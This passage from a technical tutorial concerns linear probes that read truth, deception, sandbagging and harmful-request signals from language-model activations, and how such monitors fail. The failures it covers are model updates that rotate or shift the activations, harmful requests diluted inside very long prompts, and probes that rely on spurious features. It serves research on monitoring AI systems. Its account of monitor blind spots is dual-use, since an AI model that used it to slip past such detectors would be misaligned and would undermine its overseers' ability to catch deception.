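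But the same shift can give very different results. Yoo and Skapars' 0.606 and the other test's 0.157 came from the same model and the same two datasets. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, each probe used the best layer for its training data, so poor transfer could reflect a layer poorly suited to the new data, a difference in how the model represents deception, or both.

Probe performance also depends on the language model. Ying and colleagues tested probes for other kinds of truth on sycophantic lies, using models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. AUROC was 0.74 on the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 on the larger chat model and 0.59 on the smaller one. In the test on five open models, a 70-billion-parameter model had written all the answers and the smaller models only received them as input, so their activations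 may represent another model's lie rather than their own.

The same result can look good or bad depending on the measure. The role-playing probe tested by Yoo and Skapars had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, and the refitted probe had 0.869. Dividing the first AUROC by the second, as the survey did with accuracy, gives a recovery of 70%. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both before dividing gives 29%.

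A researcher could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, the same model could answer the same questions as free text and as multiple choice, under the same definition of a lie, with probes tested at every layer. If AUROC then dropped between the two formats, the cause could not be a new subject, a different type of deception or a change in the labels.

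## Probes on a network that is itself being trained

Developers often keep training a network after someone has trained a probe on it. A plot of probe accuracy against the network's training steps can come from either of two experiments. In one, the researcher trains a probe at one checkpoint and applies this fixed probe to the others, to test whether its direction and threshold still work. In the other, the researcher trains a new probe at every checkpoint, to test whether a probe of that kind can still read the property.

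Suppose the researcher fine-tunes the language model on medical text. Afterwards, the old city probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, but a refitted probe still scores 95%. Together, but not separately, these results show that the activations still contain the information and that its encoding has moved relative to the old probe.

| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
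| Flat | Flat | The old probe still reads the property |
| Falls | Flat | The encoding moved |
| Falls | Falls | The property became harder to read, and its encoding may also have moved |
| Flat | Rises | The network gained information that the old probe doesn't read |

A flat refitted curve doesn't guarantee that every probe reads the same feature, since a refitted probe can pick up a new shortcut.

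### What rotation does to a fixed probe

Suppose the activations of true and false statements average +2 and −2 along some direction, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that reads this direction, with its threshold at zero, has an accuracy of Φ(2) = 97.7%. Further training then turns the signal direction by an angle θ, but doesn't change the distance between the class means or the noise. Only 2 cos θ of the new class mean lies along the old probe direction, so the fixed probe's accuracy is

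Φ(2 cos θ)

| Rotation θ | Fixed probe's accuracy | Fixed probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 17° | 97.2% | 0.997 | 97.7% |
| 35° | 94.9% | 0.990 | 97.7% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 0.921 | 97.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 0.500 | 97.7% |

A 35° turn lowers probe accuracy by only 2.8 points, but the drop can be much smaller or larger under different assumptions.

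For example, training might leave the old signal in place and add a new one at right angles to it, with class means of +1.4 and −1.4. The direction between the class means turns by 35°, but the fixed probe's scores don't change, so its accuracy stays at 97.7%. A refitted probe can use both signals and scores 99.3%.

Now suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in some other direction, which the old probe ignores. If training rotates the signal and this noisy direction together by 35°, the fixed probe picks up some of the large noise. The standard deviation of its scores rises from 1 to 2.98, and its accuracy falls to Φ(1.64/2.98) = 70.9%. A refitted probe would still score 97.7%.

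Changes in offset and scale can also lower accuracy without affecting AUROC. If training adds 1 to every score in the original example, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 92.0%. Scaling the activations affects accuracy unless the probe's offset b is zero, because b doesn't scale with them. Suppose w·x averages 12 for true statements and 8 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and b is −10. If all the activations shrink by 10%, the averages become 10.8 and 7.2. Many true statements now fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 90.6%.

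### From base models to distilled models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after a large change to the network. The study used four base models, which had learned to predict text but had no chat training. Each had two successors, its developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model.

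The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe ones contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and unsafe ones with similar wording, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The table gives average AUROCs. The angle is how far the direction from the mean safe activation to the mean unsafe one rotated.

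| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled: fixed probe | Distilled: refitted probe | Distilled: angle | Instruction-tuned: fixed probe | Instruction-tuned: refitted probe | Instruction-tuned: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
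| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The changes in the fixed probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. Given the uncertainty, a loss of 0.045 is still possible for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

To compare these results with the rotation formula, Tsatsos converted each AUROC into the distance between the class means in standard deviations, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Under the formula's assumptions, a fixed probe's d′ should be cos θ times that of the refitted probe. For the distilled models, the formula predicts that fixed probes keep 82–86% of the refitted probes' d′, but they kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights, as in the example with an added signal. The pattern did not hold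 consistently for the instruction-tuned models.

Distillation also rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built these controls from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median.

The decision threshold was much less reliable than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. These figures are for the base models, so only the dataset had changed. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of those harmless prompts. AUROC on OR-Bench changed little, so most of this increase probably came from a shift in the scores.

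Similar AUROCs also don't show that the probes detect harmfulness itself. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the margin was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Fixed probes after other fine-tuning

Other studies have found larger losses. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fixed probes mostly survive quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, but often fail after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. When a probe fails, the activations usually still contain the information it was trained to detect.

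Sometimes updating the network breaks only the probe's threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), refitting the probe changed the median AUROC by at most 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the intended false alarm rate. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation of each activation dimension improved the false alarm rate. Recalculating only the means gave about 76% of that improvement, so a change in offset accounted for much of the problem.

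In other cases the geometry changes in more complicated ways. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs before and after further training, and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset) between the two sets. Fitting the map requires no labels. The map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, but rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. The rest required stretching or shearing some directions, which the formula Φ(2 cos θ) leaves out.

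The property can also become harder to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while refitted probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792. According to the paper, this comparison doesn't show how much of the fixed probe's 0.150 loss came from missing information and how much from rotation. A change in offset or scale could also contribute to the 0.078 gap between the fixed and refitted probes.

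A fixed probe's score may also fall because the network now treats the property differently. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents that mention invented companies and people. As a side effect, the models became more likely to call unrelated made-up things real. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC of a truth probe trained on the original model fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on statements about what exists. The model's answers had also changed, so the probe may have been detecting a real change. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, the answers changed about as much, but the probe's AUROC fell only to 0.82.

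### Refitting probes across pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining of the language model RoBERTa for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they refitted linear probes for linguistic properties such as parts of speech. The probes made 97% of their overall improvement within the first 20% of training. Performance on facts and common sense took longer to improve, but Liu and colleagues tested these using the model's own word predictions instead of a trained classifier, so the difference in speed could partly reflect the type of test.

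Later studies also measured how far refitted probes turned. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained probes for nine language tasks on versions of BERT from five seeds. Each probe had several weight vectors, one per class, so they measured the angle between the subspaces these vectors span. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, they still turned by 5–20° between checkpoints, even for tasks on which F1 had stopped improving. The late checkpoints were many more steps apart, so the turning per step had slowed more than the angles suggest.

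van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found a similar pattern in language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten seeds. F1 rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then stayed stable for most tasks, except in the smaller models. The angle between successive probes was still about 20° at the end. If these angles mostly reflect changes in the network, a fixed probe from step 10,000 could gradually become outdated while refitted probes showed no change.

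*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* refitted probes at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. One probe distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy over layers rose from 59% before training to 94% at step 4,000, and was 95% at step 36,000. The paper also measured how much random noise in the activations the probes could tolerate. This fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mostly because the scale of the activations changed. The trend was nearly flat after the paper divided the noise by the typical size of the activations.

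The paper also tracked accuracy on sentence pairs whose moral meaning depends on context, as when someone lies "to protect" or "to humiliate" a person. Each probe was trained on three of the four kinds of pair and tested on the fourth. Accuracy rose from 55% to 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off near 82% by about step 9,000.

The training step at which a probe first does well doesn't directly show when a network learns a concept. Across the paper's four properties, the more easily a classifier could separate the sentences by their words alone, the sooner the probe reached 70% accuracy.

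A fixed probe can sometimes work over a long stretch of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. On Apertus-8B at step 2,627,000, a probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.768 for one trained at step 2,400,000. Labels of this kind can also change between checkpoints, because the model may learn to solve tasks it previously failed.

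### When refitting noise looks like a change in the network

Refitting a probe can change its accuracy and direction even if the network stays the same. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the probes for moral meaning in context first reached 70% accuracy at step 4,000 with two seeds and at step 7,000 with two others, although all four runs used the same network checkpoints. Accuracy was rising slowly at that point, so a difference of a few percentage points changed the step at which a probe reached 70% by thousands. A researcher who compared two networks using one seed for each could wrongly conclude that one had learned the property 3,000 steps earlier.

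The angle between refitted probes has the same problem. In the study of chain-of-thought activations described earlier, probes trained on different samples from an unchanged network could be about 35° apart. A similar angle between probes from two checkpoints therefore does not show that the network changed.

A simple model gives a rough correction. Suppose each probe direction combines the true signal direction with independent noise, and two probes fitted at the same checkpoint have an average cosine of c. If the signal direction rotates by φ between checkpoints, the expected cosine between probes from the two checkpoints is about c cos φ. With c = 0.82 and a measured cosine of 0.67, cos φ is 0.67/0.82 ≈ 0.82, so the signal has rotated by about 35°, compared with 48° without the correction. If the probes from both checkpoints are trained on the same statements, they may share some noise,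 and dividing by c then underestimates the rotation.

Tsatsos avoided much of this noise by measuring rotation from the class means. The class-mean directions had cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 between base and distilled models, while the weights of the original and refitted probes had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77. The study didn't measure how much two probes on the same model differ, so we can't conclude from the probes' lower cosines that the rotation was larger.

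Refitting can also change a probe's average score. Sturgeon, Africa and Black separated this effect from the effect of fine-tuning in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 characters and fitted a new truth probe to each version. They then applied the original and refitted probes to activations from both the original and the fine-tuned models. The table gives average scores over 14,400 statements.

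| Model | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Comparing the original probe on the original model with the refitted probes on the fine-tuned models gives a fall of 0.72, but using the same probe on both models gives a fall of only 0.35 or 0.29. Replacing the probe therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent change, even though the original and refitted directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 and the refitted probes were about 96% accurate.

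Choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint adds more variation, because a different layer may score highest by chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) avoided this by reading layer 24 at every checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B. A researcher can measure the remaining noise by refitting the probe several times at each checkpoint, with different seeds and training samples, and comparing the spread in accuracy within checkpoints to the change between them.

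## Choosing and reporting a probe

### The best point on a noisy curve

Suppose a researcher saves 50 checkpoints of the city probe, tests each on the same 200 statements and reports the highest accuracy. Even if every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 90%, the scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of 2.12 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 50 will average 2.25 standard errors above zero. The reported accuracy would then average nearly 95%, about 4.8 points above the true accuracy.

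The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.3 points for 10 to 5.3 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000. The candidates can be checkpoints, seeds, layers or combinations of these, so five layers with ten seeds each count as 50 candidates.

Real checkpoints are usually much more alike than this. Two checkpoints with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 18% of the statements, whereas late checkpoints of one probe might disagree on only 2%. An error that all the checkpoints share moves every score together, so it can't affect which one comes out on top. If two checkpoints typically disagree on a share d of the n statements, the best of 50 looks too good by about

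2.25 × √(d/2n)

With d = 2% and n = 200, this is 1.6 points. The formula assumes that all checkpoints are equally accurate and all pairs equally similar, so the correction is only rough.

Some checkpoints may really be better than others. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and chance adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points to each score. The highest of 50 scores is then about 1.9 points above the average. About a third of that lead, 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.7²), comes from higher true accuracy, so the chosen checkpoint is better than average by about 0.6 points.

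A separate test set removes the bias because the luck that raised a checkpoint's validation score doesn't carry over to new statements. But this works only if the test score doesn't influence the choice. If the researcher dislikes the result, switches to another layer and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set. The researcher can also avoid choosing among checkpoints by deciding in advance to use the last one.

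### Choosing with out-of-distribution data

As the ProbeDrift results showed, in-distribution validation data may be unable to separate layers that transfer well from layers that don't.

If a researcher uses negated statements to choose the layer, a fresh set of negated statements still gives a fair estimate of the probe's accuracy on negation. But the probe might fail on conjunctions or arithmetic. Testing its accuracy under a shift that the researcher hadn't prepared for requires a kind of data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

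*How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 probes on validation questions and reported results on separate test questions. Both sets of questions came from the same 18 datasets, so the winning probe's 92.8% recovered accuracy was measured on the same shifts used to select it. The probe could do worse on a new dataset.

Mallen and colleagues proposed choosing the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, a rule that requires only in-distribution labels. If the best layer scores 0.98, for example, the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.956. They proposed it because middle layers had transferred better than late ones in earlier work and in their own experiments, so those experiments are not an independent test of the rule. The rule can also select too early a layer. The probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on plain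 statements from layer 4, so the rule would select layer 4 or an earlier one, where the probes ranked negated statements backwards.

### Seeds and designs in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on 3,175 examples and saw at most mild overfitting after 1,000 epochs. But each epoch was a single full-batch step, so 1,000 epochs of small batches might overfit more.

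Their validation and test data came from different distributions. The harmless traffic in the validation set included no coding prompts, while the harmless traffic in the test set was all coding prompts. A threshold or seed that suited the validation prompts therefore had no built-in advantage on the test prompts. The main measure was a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

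They trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered test loss relative to the median seed by an average of 0.008 across designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Two unstable designs accounted for most of the average reduction, and for one linear design the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

The choice of probe design mattered more than the choice of seed. With median seeds, test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best design (0.027 in the paper's appendix). The paper describes this gap as over 13 times the gain from choosing a seed, which is true of the median gain, but the gap is about five times the average gain.

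Part of the gap may come from tuning. On a group of public datasets, the same training code gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings they had chosen for much larger probes. The same problem may have hurt the linear probe in their main comparison.

The best seed on the test set was often much better than the one chosen by validation. Averaged over the ten designs, its test loss was 0.021 below the median seed's, and choosing by validation gave only about a third of that improvement. The paper suggests that a better mix of validation data might give more. But the best of 100 seeds on a test set is partly lucky, so even a better mix couldn't be expected to gain the full 0.021.

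An automated search over designs has the same bias on a larger scale. Kramár and colleagues produced about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best-scoring programs so far. They believe much of the early improvement came from "climbing randomness", and the test results improved less than the validation curve suggested. Scoring each design on several seeds reduced the problem.

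They also calculated intervals that account for the choice of seed. They drew 100 new pairs of validation and test losses from a smoothed version of the observed ones, picked the pair with the best validation loss and recorded its test loss. Repeating this 20,000 times shows how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds, but not with another test set. The paper's intervals for language-model classifiers cover variation from the test set but not from the seed, so the two kinds of interval in its main chart measure different things. The differences among the best three designs were too small to show which was best.

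The ranking also depends on how heavily the loss weights each type of error. The researchers increased the weight on missed attacks fivefold because the probes were missing too many, and published both versions. Under the original weighting, a plain attention probe ranked third of 15 methods even though it missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts.

### Why long prompts defeated the probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on some close to a million tokens long. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or within a large amount of code.

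When a probe averages its scores over tokens, the request barely changes the result because the code is so much longer. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens scores +5 and each of 900,000 code tokens scores −1. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone.

Attention weights help less in long prompts. If each token of a harmful request gets 400 times the weight of a code token, the request receives 98% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 code tokens, but only 4% in one with 900,000.

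Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold and token scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. A compromise is to compute an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average.

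| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest token score | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
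| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe's failures on them but took 22 times the resources. The sliding-window and AlphaEvolve probes did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. But the researchers developed these designs in response to failures on long prompts, and AlphaEvolve scored its candidates partly on long prompts. Length was therefore an unseen shift for the linear and attention probes that failed, but not for the new probes.

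### Reducing noise without changing the training data

A researcher can make a probe steadier instead of searching for its best checkpoint, but the probe will usually still rely on any spurious feature. In the two-feature example, the best direction for plain statements is 45°, halfway between the truth feature and the match feature, and a probe in that direction scores 50% on negated statements.

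Smaller steps reduce the jitter around the best weights. Shrinking the step size during training allows fast progress early on and keeps the weights steady at the end. In the example, the probe's accuracy on negated statements might settle near 50% instead of swinging between 31% and 69%. If the steps shrink too soon, the weights stop moving before they reach the best values, and the flat curve looks like convergence.

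Solving regularised logistic regression to convergence removes step noise and the effect of the seed, but the solution still depends on the training sample and the strength of the penalty. In the two-feature example, the solution lies at 45° for every penalty strength because the penalty applies equally to both weights.

A difference-of-means probe has no steps, seed or training curve at all. In the example, its weights are (4, 4), which is again 45°.

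Real activations contain features of this kind. *Truth is Universal* removed two general truth directions from activations and found that a linear probe could still separate true and false statements about cities, but the direction it used failed on other topics. Such a feature is present in every training run, so reducing noise can't get rid of it.

Changing the training data can make a probe more accurate on out-of-distribution data. If half of the training statements in the two-feature example are negated, the match feature averages zero for both true and false statements. The difference of means becomes (4, 0), which has an angle of 0°, and accuracy is 97.7% on both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that adding each statement's opposite to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets. When they trained on the cities dataset and its opposites, most of the gain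 was on negated statements about Spanish words. In a later comment on the survey of truth probes, Marks noted that training on negated statements often made transfer to unnegated ones slightly worse.

### Difference of means, logistic regression and LDA

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference of means and corrects it for noise. Its weight vector is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average true and false activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

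The correction helps when an unrelated feature overlaps with the truth direction. Suppose the mean activations of true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A second feature, such as sentence length, adds (0.6, 0.8) times a random number with a standard deviation of 3. The difference of means points along (1, 0) and picks up a lot of this variation. LDA's direction is rotated 36° from (1, 0), which cancels most of it. The table shows what happens if the second feature changes in new data.

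| Second feature in the new data | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Along (0.6, 0.8), as in training | 70% | 95% |
| Along (0.6, −0.8) | 70% | 61% |
| Absent | 98% | 95% |

LDA is much better than the simpler probe when the noise has the same pattern as in the training data. If the pattern changes, LDA's correction for the noise can add noise that the simpler probe would have avoided.

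LDA also needs a good estimate of Σ, whereas the difference of means needs only two averages. In 5,120 dimensions, Σ has about 13 million distinct entries, and 2,400 statements are too few even to make the estimate invertible without regularisation.

Published comparisons partly agree with this account. In the 2024 survey, LDA did better than difference of means on the training dataset but worse on others, and Marks reported the same pattern in the comments. The survey's best probe used difference of means. Mallen and colleagues found that difference of means recovered 69% of the AUROC gap in the transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, compared with 68% for logistic regression and 60% for LDA.

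Marks and Tegmark found that difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but less well on the 7B model. They used the LDA correction only when testing on the training dataset, so their in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores for difference of means come from different probes.

They also found that the difference of means was usually better for changing the model's answers. On the 13B model, adding the difference-of-means direction learned from cities to false statements about Spanish words moved the answers 77% of the way to those for true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text moved them 70% of the way, even though probes trained on that text were poor truth classifiers, so a strong effect on answers doesn't establish that a direction is a good detector.

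Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on three behaviours, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each probe either averaged over tokens or used only the last one. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test data | Average: difference of means | Average: logistic regression | Last token: difference of means | Last token: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, held-out | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.996 |
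| Deception, AI Liar | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.818 |
| Deception, role-playing | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| High stakes, held-out | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.968 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| Sycophancy, held-out | 0.928 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 |

Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is reliably better on new data. When the probes averaged over tokens, logistic regression did better on three of the four out-of-distribution sets. When they used the last token, difference of means did better on three and tied on the fourth, even though logistic regression was clearly ahead on two of the three held-out sets. The comparison is slightly biased towards difference of means, because Bajwa and Poesio used that method to choose the layer. Fitting both probes takes little enough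 compute to do every time, and a large gap between them would suggest that the result depends on how the probe handles noise.

### Averaging probes

As mentioned earlier, averaging the weights of linear probes averages their scores exactly. For K probes,

(1/K) Σ (wₖ·x + bₖ) = w̄·x + b̄

where w̄ and b̄ are the average weights and offset. The combined probe therefore costs no more to run than a single one. If each probe standardises activations in its own way, the researcher first has to absorb that step into its weights and offset.

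The equality doesn't hold for probabilities or votes. If three probes give a statement scores of 3, −1 and −1, the average score is positive, so the combined probe classifies the statement as true. The average probability is 0.497, so averaging probabilities gives "false", as does a majority vote. A probe with very large weights can also dominate the average score, so it helps to put the scores on a common scale before averaging.

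Averaging weights also fails for MLP probes. Suppose one probe has two hidden units, which compute the positive parts of x₁ and x₂, and its score is the first minus the second. A second probe is identical except that its units are in the opposite order, so it gives the same scores, and averaging the two probes' scores changes nothing. But if their weights are averaged, both units compute the positive part of (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so every score is zero. For probes trained from different seeds, it is safer to average the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio did with their three attention probes.

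The variation that averaging removes depends on how the probes differ. Averaging late checkpoints of one run reduces step noise, and it made accuracy on new data much steadier in Arpit and colleagues' image networks. Averaging helps less when neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same. Given the correlations calculated earlier for one weight, averaging 20 checkpoints saved an epoch apart reduces step noise about as much as averaging 17 independent ones at a step size of 0.1, but only about as much as averaging 3 at 0.01.

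All checkpoints of one run also share the part of the initial weights that gradient descent can't change. Averaging over seeds shrinks this part. To reduce variation from the choice of training statements, the researcher has to train the probes on different samples.

None of these averages removes a spurious feature that all the probes use. Averaging can reduce the bias if the probes rely on different spurious features, for instance because they were trained on datasets with different shortcuts.

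### What to report

The following example uses invented results for a probe that detects true statements. The researcher writes down the selection rule before training and reports these details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,000 distinct statements about 1,000 cities, all from one template |
| Split | By country, with 400 statements for validation and 600 for testing |
| Training | Logistic loss with weight decay, starting from zero; 1,200 steps in batches of 100 (60 epochs); step size shrinking to zero |
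| Candidates | Five layers and three strengths of weight decay, 15 in all |
| Selection rule | Highest mean AUROC on the validation statements and 400 negated ones, always at the last checkpoint |
| Seeds | Ten, with the final probe averaging their weights |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling whole countries, or words or sums where there are no countries |
| Baselines | A classifier that sees only the words, a probe on an untrained network, a difference-of-means probe and random directions |

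Random directions are a stricter baseline than an AUROC of 0.5. Mallen and colleagues drew 10 million of them, chose the sign of each using the training distribution, and measured how well each transferred. Some separated the classes reasonably well.

The next table gives the invented results. None of the unseen sets had any influence on the choice of probe.

| Test set | Role | Accuracy (95% interval) | Range over seeds | AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC |
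|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 city statements | In-distribution | 94% (91–96%) | 93–95% | 0.98 | Not needed |
| 500 new negated statements | Same shift as used for choosing | 90% (86–93%) | 87–92% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 500 pairs of city facts joined by "and" | Near, unseen | 86% (82–90%) | 81–89% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 350 Spanish words | Far, unseen | 74% (69–79%) | 66–80% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 600 sums | Far, unseen | 55% (51–59%) | 49–60% | 0.57 | 0.95 |

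The accuracy intervals account for the choice of test examples, and the range over seeds accounts for the order of training examples. Neither accounts for the choice of training cities, so the researcher also retrains the probe on ten resampled sets of countries and reports the spread across them separately. The probe ranks Spanish words well but needs a different threshold for them. A new threshold wouldn't help on sums, because the probe's ranking of them is close to chance.

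Each out-of-distribution set needs its own row in the results table. Bajwa and Poesio also combined their two deception sets, and logistic regression with averaged tokens scored 0.722 on the combination. It scored 0.974 on AI Liar, whose format resembles the training data, and 0.706 on role-playing, which is further from the training data. AI Liar has only 54 examples and role-playing has 742, so the combined score mostly reflects role-playing.

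If the probe will serve as an alarm, the report should also give the share of cases it catches at an acceptable false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attention probe that Bajwa and Poesio trained to detect high-stakes situations caught 94.4% of them in held-out data, but only 7.3% in real conversations. Its AUROC fell much less sharply, from 0.996 to 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio omit the share caught for sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, where a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%.

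A claim about the probe's direction requires evidence that the direction is stable. The researcher can apply the ten probes trained on resampled countries to the same test statements and report the correlations between their scores. These correlations are the Mahalanobis cosines described earlier. In simulations by Ying and colleagues, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 96% to nearly 100% of the variation in out-of-distribution AUROC, while the ordinary cosine between weight vectors explained 1% to 55%.
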